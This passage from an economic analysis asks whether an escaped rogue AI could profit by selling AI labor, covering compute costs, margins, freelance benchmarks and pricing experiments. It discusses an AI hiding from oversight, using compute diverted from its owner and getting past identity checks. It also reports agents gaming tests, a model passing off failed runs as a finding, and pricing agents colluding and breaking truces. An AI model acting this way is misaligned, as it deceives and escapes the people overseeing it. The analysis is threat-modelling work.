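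A rogue AI might also have too little work to run efficiently. ZURB's *Kimi K3 Broke the Rule That Open Meant Cheap* cites an engineer's calculation that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, needs 1,488 gigabytes of chip memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill 19 of them, at about $45 an hour in total. Only about 1.8 percent of the model's parameters are used at a given moment, but the rest still take up memory. A large provider spreads that expense over many customers. A rogue AI with a few translation jobs would pay for the same memory and finish far less work, so its β could be well above α. It could buy access to a model from a lawful provider, but it would pay a markup and face the provider's checks.

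A rogue AI could also have a β below α, for example if it had escaped from a company that was not yet selling its best model. The section "How much could be earned before prices fall, and afterwards" covers how long such a lead would last.

### Whether ignoring the rules saves money

A rogue AI could skip the safety testing, monitoring, audits, insurance and taxes that a lawful company pays for. Suppose the rules add a fraction c to lawful sellers' compute costs, and competition passes this on to customers. The price becomes (1 + c) × A × α. With the same 10 percent discount and 20 percent hiding cost, an equally efficient rogue AI breaks even only when c reaches 33 percent. If monitoring and paperwork added 5 percent, it would still lose about 21 percent of what it spends on each job.

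Some of the saving would also disappear, because customers value part of what compliance pays for. Klein and Wieczorek run a company that builds systems for AI agents. Their paper *The Headless Firm* (2026) models such businesses and includes two costs that grow with the number of tasks: checking the output, and governance, such as audits. If a lawful seller spends 50 cents checking a translation, the customer gets a checked translation. Someone who buys an unchecked one has to check it or live with the mistakes, and will want about 50 cents off. The same is true of insurance that compensates the customer for errors.

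The rogue AI saves money when it ignores rules that benefit people other than its customer. A lawful company might spend compute to prevent its AI from harming outsiders, and a customer who cares only about the translation will not pay for that. The saving could be large in a heavily regulated field, but customers there also tend to want proof that their suppliers are licensed.

Taxes on profit matter little in a competitive market because there is hardly any profit to tax. A lawful seller who makes a 20-cent profit on a $10.20 translation owes 5 cents at a 25 percent rate. Sales taxes matter more. With a 20 percent value-added tax, a private customer pays $12 for a translation that costs $10 to produce. A rogue AI that kept the tax would receive $10.80 after its identity discount, and its loss would shrink from 25 percent to 10 percent. Business customers can usually reclaim the tax, so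 the AI would gain nothing by evading it on sales to them.

Lawful sellers may also need to recover the cost of training, the item on Hanson's list that a rogue AI might keep for itself. If that added $5 to the $10 of compute in each translation, the rogue AI would receive $13.50, spend $12 and make 12.5 percent. But training is already paid for when the model goes on sale, and a seller under pressure may accept any price that covers the compute, so the rogue AI benefits only while lawful sellers can charge more than that.

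### Compute that the AI does not pay for

The main exception to all of this is a rogue AI that gets its compute for free. It might run secretly on the computers of the company that developed it, or a human ally might lend it a data center. ("Illicit work and theft" deals with hacking.) The AI's income from H hours of free compute is

income = (1 − d) × A × H × α/β

For an equally efficient AI with no identity discount, this is A × H, the price of renting the same compute. Competition therefore lowers the AI's income to the rental value of its compute, not to zero.

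A thousand H100 chips would rent for about $20.6 million a year at $2.35 per chip per hour, the price SemiAnalysis gives for a one-year contract in March 2026. A 10 percent identity discount would reduce that to $18.5 million. Rental prices have since risen. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October. Before any discount, the same chips would rent for $24.0 million a year at $2.74 an hour and $30.9 million at $3.53.

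A rogue AI's income from compute it doesn't pay for rises in proportion to the price of compute, so a chip shortage would help an AI hidden inside a data center.

The owner of the chips loses what the AI gains. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies this loss in a model where companies put AI agents in charge of computing capacity, and the agents can divert some of it to an unauthorized task. The agents pursue both their company's profit and a score from the unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. When agents divert more compute, employees have less useful AI work to build on, so companies want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to stop diverting.

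That restraint depends on the agents caring about profit. A rogue AI that didn't care about its owner's income would take as much compute as it could without being caught, so the main limit would be how closely the owner watched. At $2.35 an hour, 1,000 missing chips cost the owner $56,400 a day, and the owner has more reason to look for them as the price of compute rises. In Pinter's model, companies can also pay to verify what their agents are doing. If they all verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the benefit. This side effect also occurs only if the agents care about profit.

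Free compute would not necessarily let the AI grow quickly. With $18.5 million a year and a hiding cost of 20 percent, it could rent another 750 chips. If it used them to sell more translations, it would lose 25 percent on each one, as any AI that pays for its compute would. It would have a steady income to spend on its goals, but that income would not compound unless the AI found a better investment or more free compute.

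### Price, margin and total profit

A rogue AI could earn a lot even if AI work is cheap, because a low price can still leave a high margin, and a low margin can still yield a large total profit on enough sales. A translation that sells for 10 cents and costs 5 cents to produce has a margin of 100 percent over cost. A seller with a 2 percent margin over cost makes $20 million on costs of $1 billion, about as much as the rental value of the 1,000 free chips.

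Large volume can make up for a thin margin as long as the margin is positive. A seller that loses $3 per manual loses $3 million on a million manuals. Higher volume could help that seller only by lowering its cost per manual, for example by keeping all 19 of those H100s busy.

Even a thin margin adds up quickly if customers pay fast. An AI that makes 2 percent every ten hours and reinvests everything doubles its money in about 15 days. If customers pay a month after delivery, doubling at the same margin takes nearly three years. Slow payment can hold back a rogue AI's growth even when it receives the full price.

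Demand would also limit what a rogue AI could earn. Freelancer.com handled $85 million of contracts in 2024, according to Cui. An AI that won 1 percent of that work at a 2 percent margin would make about $16,700 a year, which is not enough to rent one H100 for that year. If it won all of the work at the same margin, it would make about $1.7 million. The wider market for remote work is far larger than one platform, and very cheap AI labor might create demand for work that nobody buys today. But lawful sellers, who don't have to hide, would compete for those new customers too.

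A large business is also harder to conceal. The forum post *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped AI would need to hide, improve itself and accumulate resources, and that each of these interferes with the others. Some laws make it harder to earn money while hiding because they tie identity checks to sales. Under the US INFORM Consumers Act, online marketplaces must collect bank and tax details from anyone with at least 200 sales and more than $5,000 in revenue over 12 months, as *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case* explains. The Act covers consumer goods, not services such as translation, but it shows how low a threshold can be. At $2.35 an hour, $5,000 rents one H100 for about 89 days.

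With thinner margins, a rogue AI has to make more sales to earn the same profit. If it charges $10 to translate a manual and keeps a 50 percent margin, it makes $1 million in profit from 200,000 manuals. At 2 percent, it has to translate five million, with 25 times as many deliveries and payments that could attract attention.

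## How far real markets have moved

Lawful AI labor is already cheap for short writing and translation jobs, and customers now do many of these jobs themselves with a chatbot. A rogue AI that sold short translations would therefore struggle to find paying customers. Lawful AI labor is much less abundant for larger freelance projects because the best AI agents still fail at most of them, so a rogue AI that sold those projects would have to succeed where leading models usually fail.

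### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can finish a freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced it in October 2025. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 Upwork freelancers took part, and reviewers narrowed 550 finished projects to 240. Those 240 had cost $143,991 in total, an average of about $600, though half cost $200 or less.

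In one project, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

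When the index launched, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent.

Part of the improvement probably came from a more generous setup. At launch, agents could spend $30 on each project. In July, the limit was $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5, and a separate critic agent checked each draft and sent it back for corrections.

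Some early reports gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that this score covered only the 218 projects tested before US export controls interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6 percent. Scale Labs' leaderboard has no scores for Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so the best score is probably higher by now.

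### What an agent could earn from these projects

Suppose a client pays V for accepted work and nothing for rejected work. An agent that spends C on each attempt and succeeds a fraction s of the time expects to make

profit per project = s × V − C

The agent's cost per accepted project is C/s, because it also pays for the failures. The table uses the average price of $600 and assumes the agent takes every job and always spends its whole budget.

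| Agent | Success rate (s) | Budget (C) | Expected revenue | Expected profit | Cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | $30 | $15 | −$15 | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $37.50 | −$12.50 | $800 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $50 | $0 | $600 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $95 | −$55 | $949 |

Fable 5 would lose $55 per project, and Opus 4.8 would break even. The real results would be somewhat better, because the Center for AI Safety chose limits that most projects would not reach. The budgets also depend on the prices developers charge for their models, which may be higher than the cost of compute.

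Even so, these costs help explain why AI has not yet driven down the price of such work. A company that used Fable 5 for every project might spend $949 for each one a client accepted, while a professional charges $600. At that cost, the company couldn't undercut professionals on every project without losing money.

An agent would do far better if it could pick the jobs it can finish. On a $600 job that it was sure to complete, it would spend $150 and keep $450, a margin of 300 percent over cost. It would break even if it completed a quarter of the $600 jobs it took, or three quarters of the jobs if they paid $200.

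An agent can choose jobs partly by the type of work. Scale Labs reports that early agents succeeded mostly at audio work, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval. Length is a poor guide, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music. An agent could therefore bid on long jobs, which presumably pay more.

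A rogue AI would have more trouble judging its own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens the finished files and decides whether a client would accept them, and tuned it to match human decisions about older models. The judge approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25 percent. Even if it approved everything that people accepted, a client would have rejected about 65 percent of the work it approved. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make a realistic picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An agent that relied on a judge like this would deliver a lot of bad work after already paying for the compute.

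The $450 profit also depends on clients continuing to pay what human workers charge. Once lawful sellers learn which jobs AI can finish, they can offer to do them for a little over $150. A rogue AI could then keep earning more only if it were better than those sellers at the work or at recognizing which jobs it can do. Clients would still pay $600 for jobs that no available model can do, but an ordinary rogue AI couldn't do those either.

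### Other tests of paid work

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that tests like this index consist of well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client. An AI working for itself would also have to find clients, and the agents in the two business experiments described earlier were bad at that.

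Scores on other tests vary widely with the choice of tasks. The best model scores 75.5 percent on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which uses tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting that take professionals several hours. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12 percent on that test.

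At Epoch AI, researchers tried models on their own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. Epoch would have rejected or returned every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

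Epoch did drop one task from the test, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If other employers do the same, lawful AI labor will become abundant one task at a time. A model that meets 65 percent of the requirements earns nothing from a client who pays only for acceptable work. Once it meets all of them, every lawful copy can do the job too.

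Software is probably the closest to that point. After using more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space rated it a fully capable AI engineer. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and developers charge by the token.)

### Fewer small jobs for freelancers

Demand for freelance work that AI does well has already fallen sharply. According to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories had fewer new projects in 2025. New projects fell by 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking, and 20 percent in translation. In early 2026, Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less.

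Some of these customers now do the work themselves with a chatbot, pasting a document into ChatGPT instead of paying someone to translate it. A rogue AI that sells translations would then have to compete with the price of a chatbot subscription, which the customer may already have. Beginners have lost the most work. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market, and a rogue AI with no work history would have to start with jobs like these.

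Work that involves AI is growing, but some of it pays less per contract. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork clients signed 90 percent more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, while average pay per contract fell by 13 percent. That could mean lower prices or smaller jobs. In November, *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both findings can be right if simple AI work is getting cheaper while clients also commission bigger projects that combine several tasks. A freelancer who uses AI well can profit from those bigger projects, and so could a rogue AI if it could complete them.

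### Whether clients now shop on price

If AI makes workers interchangeable, clients should care less about a worker's skills and more about price. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) tested this with data on 49,610 Upwork workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

Siddiq and Zhang divided what a client can see about a worker into four parts: the worker's self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform, and hourly rate. For each quarter, they used a statistical model to predict from this information how many contracts each worker would get. They ran the model with all 16 combinations of the four parts and measured how much each part raised or lowered the prediction on average. They then compared how these effects changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in jobs where AI can do a lot, such as translation, and in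 jobs where they rated it as little help.

In the most exposed jobs, the combined contribution of the three skill-related parts to predicted demand fell by about 7.8 percent relative to unexposed jobs. The contribution of price rose by about 1.1 percent. These changes were larger in the last four quarters, at 10.1 percent and 1.8 percent.

The 7.8 percent figure is less informative than it looks. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, and actual demand for workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 7.0 percent, so at least one contribution had to fall. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and put more weight on the contribution of price, which rose while the total fell.

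That rise could still mean that clients had begun to treat a high rate as a sign of quality. To check, Siddiq and Zhang compared demand for the more expensive half of workers with demand for the cheaper half. In exposed jobs, relative demand shifted toward the cheaper half by an extra 7.9 percent in the last four quarters. Over the whole period after ChatGPT's release, the shift was 3.2 percent, which could easily be chance.

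The evidence for a shift to cheaper workers is moderate. Siddiq and Zhang randomly reassigned the AI exposure scores among job categories 2,000 times, and 12.4 percent of these shuffles produced an effect at least as large as the observed 7.9 percent. In the real data, the demand advantage of highly skilled workers also fell 10.3 percent, and only 0.5 percent of the shuffles produced both effects at least as strongly. The contribution of price had also begun to move before ChatGPT, by about a seventh as much as it did afterward.

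The exposure scores seem out of date. They measure how much a language model alone can speed up a task. Graphic design and audio production score zero, most software development scores 0.053, and translation scores 0.8. But logos and sound effects were among the things early agents did best on the Remote Labor Index. If AI has also changed the market for jobs scored as unexposed, the study probably underestimates its effect.

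The study's main limitation for the price argument is that it measures whom clients hire, not whether rates have fallen. Siddiq and Zhang had only the hourly rates that workers advertised in March 2026, and workers who had closed their accounts were missing. Where they could see the hourly rates clients paid, a typical worker's rate had changed little compared with the differences in rates between workers. Clients hiring for exposed jobs may be moving toward cheaper freelancers before freelancers in general cut their rates.

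The study is also relevant to the identity discount. Reputation was one of the parts whose contribution fell, which suggests that a newcomer without reviews now loses less business. But *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers on Freelancer.com trust polished cover letters less now that AI can write them, and rely more on past work on the platform. A rogue AI could write an excellent letter but would have no past work there. Even if clients cared only about price, it would have to pass the platform's identity checks.

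### Chip rents and model prices

While AI was taking over small jobs, the price of compute went up. The hourly rate for an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose nearly 40 percent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in demand for chips to AI coding tools, open-weight models and new funding for AI companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to more than $25 billion. By spring, customers had reserved the new supply of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips through September.

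Rents seem to have stayed high. EconoTimes reported $2.74 for H100 transactions in October 2026, which is higher than the March figure, although the October figure may not refer to one-year contracts.

The price of using top models fell over the same year. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini 2026) describes the cut as part of a price war and puts the new price 20 percent below that of GPT-6 Astra. A cut of this size would reduce an agent's $150 bill to $120 if it used the same number of tokens, so the agent would break even on $600 jobs by succeeding at 20 percent of them instead of 25 percent.

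Models can get cheaper while chips get more expensive because each chip does more work. SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell chips now produce up to 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation (which includes the H100) did a year earlier. In Restrepo's formula, the price of an hour of compute (A) has risen but the number of hours a job takes (α) has fallen. If A rises by 40 percent and α halves, the job costs 30 percent less.

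A rogue AI on old chips could miss out on this improvement. Suppose it breaks even on a job that sells for $10 and uses $10 of H100 time. If the H100 rent rises by 40 percent and the price of the job falls by 20 percent, it spends $14 to earn $8. Better software would help it, but lawful sellers would have that software too.

The best models are still too expensive for much ordinary work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Lawful sellers will use cheaper models for those tasks where they can, and people will do the rest.

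### How demand squeezes the gap

When AI becomes good at a job, the price at first stays near what people charge, well above the cost of compute. SemiAnalysis puts customers' return on AI tools at five to ten times what they spend, so they can afford to bid more for compute. As companies take on more of this profitable work, they need more chips, which raises chip rents and so the cost of every job. They also compete for customers, which lowers the price of the work.

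Suppose a project sells for $600 and takes 50 hours on an H100. At $1.70 an hour, the compute costs $85 and the seller keeps $515. Other companies then start selling the same service. Their demand for chips raises the rent to $2.35 an hour, so the compute costs $117.50, or 38 percent more, while competition lowers the price of the project to $400. The seller now keeps $282.50, which is 45 percent less than before.

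If chips remain scarce, rising compute rents could close the gap even if the price of the project doesn't fall. At $12 an hour, 50 hours of compute would cost the full $600, but current rents are far below that.

The gap can also widen temporarily if demand for AI work grows faster than the number of companies able to supply it. In 2026 SemiAnalysis reported widening margins at companies that sell access to AI models (see the next section). A rogue AI could have shared in those profits if clients had accepted its work.

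A rogue AI could also have gained from rising rents by signing a lease early, though only until the lease ran out. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for a year in October 2025, at $1.70 an hour per chip, was paying $15,600 a day less by March than a new customer would have paid for the same chips.

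## Whether AI sellers would really compete prices down

Competition has not yet pushed the price of the best AI models down to the cost of running them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving its customers, which left about 85 cents of every dollar. A rogue AI with its own copy of a comparable model could charge much less than Anthropic and still make a large profit. How long that opportunity would last depends on whether rivals force prices down or find ways to avoid competing.

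### Gross margins

A company's gross margin, g, is the share of its revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. (The rogue AI's margin in the earlier examples is a share of cost instead.) If the companies that run AI models keep a gross margin of g, a job that takes α hours of compute costs the customer

price = A × α / (1 − g)

A model developer with a gross margin of 50 percent charges customers twice what the compute costs. Many companies that sell AI work don't run their own models, so they have to pay that price. A translation agency that pays Anthropic $20 per manual can't charge $12 for long, however many agencies it competes with.

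A rogue AI that runs its own copy of a model on rented chips pays only for the chips. With the identity discount d and hiding cost t from before, its margin becomes

margin = (1 − d)α / ((1 − g)(1 + t)β) − 1

The table applies this to a job that needs $10 of compute no matter who does it, assuming a 10 percent discount and a 20 percent hiding cost.

| Lawful sellers' gross margin (g) | Price of the job | Rogue AI's revenue | Its compute bill | Its margin |
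|---|---|---|---|---|
| −25% (selling below cost) | $8.00 | $7.20 | $12.00 | −40% |
| 0% | $10.00 | $9.00 | $12.00 | −25% |
| 25% | $13.33 | $12.00 | $12.00 | 0% |
| 44% | $17.86 | $16.07 | $12.00 | 34% |
| 85% | $66.67 | $60.00 | $12.00 | 400% |

The 44 percent gross margin comes from a June 2026 estimate, made before Anthropic published its accounts. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, started from a projection that Anthropic would spend 56 cents on compute for every dollar of second-quarter revenue. At that margin, the rogue AI gains 34 percent instead of losing 25 percent, and ten rounds of reinvestment turn $10 into about $186.

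Those 56 cents seem to include compute for research. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, compares revenue with all spending on compute and infrastructure, which works out to 48 cents of spending per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. Serving customers cost only about 15 cents per dollar in the first half of the year. A rogue AI with a finished model can sell its work without doing any research, so the 85 percent left after serving customers is the better figure here. That figure is still an average over all of Anthropic's products, and it depends on which computing the company counts as research.

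At 85 percent, the AI would make $48 on a job that cost it $12. It would still break even if customers demanded a discount of 82 percent, or if it used five times as much compute as Anthropic for the same job. It could reach that compute limit just by having so few customers that its chips sat idle four-fifths of the time.

The gross margin also means that a rogue copy of Fable 5 could profit from freelance projects that would lose money for a lawful freelancer using the same model. The freelancer would lose $55 on an average project in the Remote Labor Index, paying up to $150 for model access to earn an expected $95. If Anthropic's average margin holds for Fable 5, the compute behind that $150 costs only $22.50. A rogue copy with the same handicaps as before would expect $85.50 in revenue, spend $27 and keep $58.50 per project. However, clients would reject about five of every six projects,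 so the copy would also get many bad reviews.

Renting chips at short notice would take away some of this profit. Anthropic's amended prospectus attributes its third-quarter operating loss partly to $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. It made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending for the quarter, while a rogue AI might have to rent all its compute this way. If short-term compute cost 53 percent more, as on-demand H100s did in late 2025, the AI would pay about 26 percent more per hour than Anthropic's average. That is a serious handicap when prices are close to cost, but it barely matters at a gross margin of 85 percent.

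### Who would buy from it

Customers pay part of Anthropic's markup for things that a rogue AI couldn't easily supply. Rolfes argues that open-weight models are catching up on benchmarks but lack the support and software integrations that keep the biggest customers from leaving. Customers who spend at least $100,000 a year bring in 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra. Few of them would send confidential code to an anonymous seller, even at an 82 percent discount.

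The other 26 percent, about $9.2 billion in the year to September 2026, came from some 40 million smaller customers. They are less likely to investigate a supplier, but they spend an average of only about $230 a year each. A rogue AI would need about 4,400 of them to bring in $1 million a year at Anthropic's prices, and several times as many if it charged much less.

Large customers also negotiate lower prices. Rolfes guessed that Anthropic's gross margin on its heaviest users might be only 15 to 25 percent. If so, a rogue AI selling to them would lose 12 percent or, at best, break even. Anthropic's overall margin turned out to be much higher than Rolfes expected, so this guess is probably too low as well. Still, a rogue AI would probably have the least room to undercut prices for the largest customers.

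### What could bring the margins down

Anthropic's gross margin pays for research, among other things. If rivals forced the price of AI work down to the cost of serving customers, no developer could pay for its next model's training from sales. Developers can therefore compete hard, earn little or no profit and still charge several times the cost of the compute they use to serve customers.

Open-weight models limit how much AI sellers can mark up their prices. Any company with enough chips can run Kimi K3, and Sacra notes that several independent providers compete to serve models like it. Providers selling the same model compete mainly on price and reliability. The developer of a closed model can charge more than they do, but only by as much as its better results are worth to the customer.

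Imagine that providers of an open model translate a manual for $15, which just covers their compute. A closed model needs $10 of compute, and customers value its slightly better translation at an extra $2. Its developer can charge up to $17, for a gross margin of 41 percent. Once the open model improves enough to produce an equally good translation with $10 of compute, the developer can charge no more than $10. A rogue copy of either model would then be back to losing 25 percent on each job. ("How much could be earned before prices fall, and afterwards" discusses how far open models lag behind.)

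So far, the pressure on Anthropic's prices looks mild. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that cheaper new versions and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.4 percent of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. Starting from a gross margin of 85 percent, prices would have to fall by 80 percent before a rogue AI with the usual handicaps stopped making a profit. At 3.4 percent a quarter, with no change in costs, that would take more than 11 years. One quarter is a poor guide to a market this young, but it shows that a real price war can still leave prices far above cost.

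Prices could fall much faster if demand were lower than expected. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026, but many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A company that has to pay for its chips anyway is better off running them for a low price than leaving them idle, so several such companies could drive the price of AI work below what the chips cost them. Chip rents would presumably drop too, which would offset some of the lost income for a rogue AI that rented chips by the hour.

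Some prices may already be below cost. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), the lowest prices in this year's price war are less than the cost of serving customers, and private lenders cover the difference. A rogue AI that ran its own copy of a model would lose money against such sellers, as in the first row of the table. It would do better to buy the subsidized access itself, if it could get past the seller's checks. Those checks do not stop everyone. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. But lawful sellers could buy the subsidized access too, so it would give the rogue AI no advantage over them.

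### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Sellers can also keep prices high by not undercutting one another, and they may not need an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, each model chose a price, then saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The researchers told each model to maximize its firm's long-run profit. They did not suggest collusion, explain how demand worked or reveal that the rival was also a computer, and the models could not exchange messages.

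The researchers compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. This can be above cost even without collusion, because some customers prefer one product to the other. In the type of demand model that Fish and colleagues used, it works out to

price = cost + m / (1 − s)

where s is the seller's share of all potential customers and m measures how different the products seem to them. If m is $1 and two sellers split the whole market, each charges $2 above cost. With ten sellers the markup is $1.11, and no number of sellers brings it below $1. If the products are so alike that m is only 5 cents, two sellers are enough to bring the markup down to 10 cents.

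Low prices for AI work may therefore depend less on the number of sellers than on how similar their models are. Copies of the same open-weight model are about as similar as products can be. Closed models with different strengths are less similar, so their developers could charge a markup indefinitely without colluding.

The models in the experiment quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level, though how far above depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. When the instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. When the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

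The models kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Those that charged more also wrote more about avoiding one. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage from another session that warned against price wars. The model then charged substantially more than it had without the warning. Models also tended to respond to a rival's low price with several rounds of low prices, which gave the rival a reason not to cut its price.

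Fish and colleagues got similar results with GPT-5.2, a newer model. They also found this behavior when the two firms used different pricing algorithms, when demand was uneven, and in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the amount bid. Freelancers competing for a job are in a similar contest, except that a lower bid improves their chances. Fish and colleagues also cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills were more inclined to undercut. More capable AI sellers might likewise be less likely to start a price war.

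Two firms are the easiest case, however. In the textbook account of collusion, n sellers share a monopoly profit of, say, $100 a round. A seller who undercuts the others takes almost the whole $100 once, and then earns nothing because a permanent price war follows. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars now, staying in the group pays when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, and 100 sellers need 0.99. AI sellers could change their prices every hour, and at an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar an hour from now is worth about 0.99999 dollars today. By this test, even tens of thousands of sellers could collude.

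The test assumes that everyone notices a price cut immediately and that no new sellers arrive. Neither is likely for freelance work. Clients and freelancers often negotiate prices in private, so a seller could offer secret discounts for a long time. Anyone with enough chips can also download an open-weight model and start competing. A rogue AI could enter the market this way and offer secret discounts, and it would profit from the high price without having promised to maintain it.

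### Price floors in a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has given models the chance to make explicit deals. In a competition it ran in July 2026, three models operated vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They could send one another emails, goods and money. They knew their rivals were AIs, but not which ones.

All three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the others agreed. Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. If each machine had been selling 30 bottles a day at $2.15, each would have made a daily profit of $19.50. By charging a cent less, Sol might sell all 90 bottles and make $57.60 a day until its rivals responded.

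TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and a division of the products among the sellers. The only authority the models could complain to was a management address that sent the same automatic reply to every message.

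Models differ in how willing they are to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes five earlier runs in which only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. A single seller that refuses can undermine a price floor for everyone, so developers who train their models to obey antitrust law would also make it harder for a rogue AI to earn money.

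The final balances give a rough idea of how competition affected profits. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs without rivals, starting each with $500. In the July competition, it finished with about $7,000, behind Sol at $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 at $3,200, according to TechFeed. (TechRepublic and Vending Times (2026) mistakenly present the $11,182 average as the competition result.) Opus 5's balance was therefore about 37 percent lower with two competitors, but its profit was still far from the near-zero level expected under the cheap-labor argument.

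This comparison is only a rough measure of the effect of competition. The three machines together finished with about $17,600, more than Opus 5 made alone, so the total amount to be earned was not fixed. The competing models also put effort into deals and betrayals, which a lone operator doesn't need. And Opus 5 alone earned far less than a full monopoly profit. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the same simulation without rivals.

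The instructions may explain why these models betrayed one another while those in the pricing experiment did not. Andon Labs told each model to make more money than the others, so taking a sale from Opus 5 helped Sol both by raising its own balance and by lowering a rival's. Real companies care mostly about their own profit, so the experiment by Fish and colleagues is more realistic in that respect. The vending competition is more realistic in having a third seller and in letting the sellers talk, which real sellers can do even where the law forbids them to discuss prices.

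### Copies that limit their own numbers

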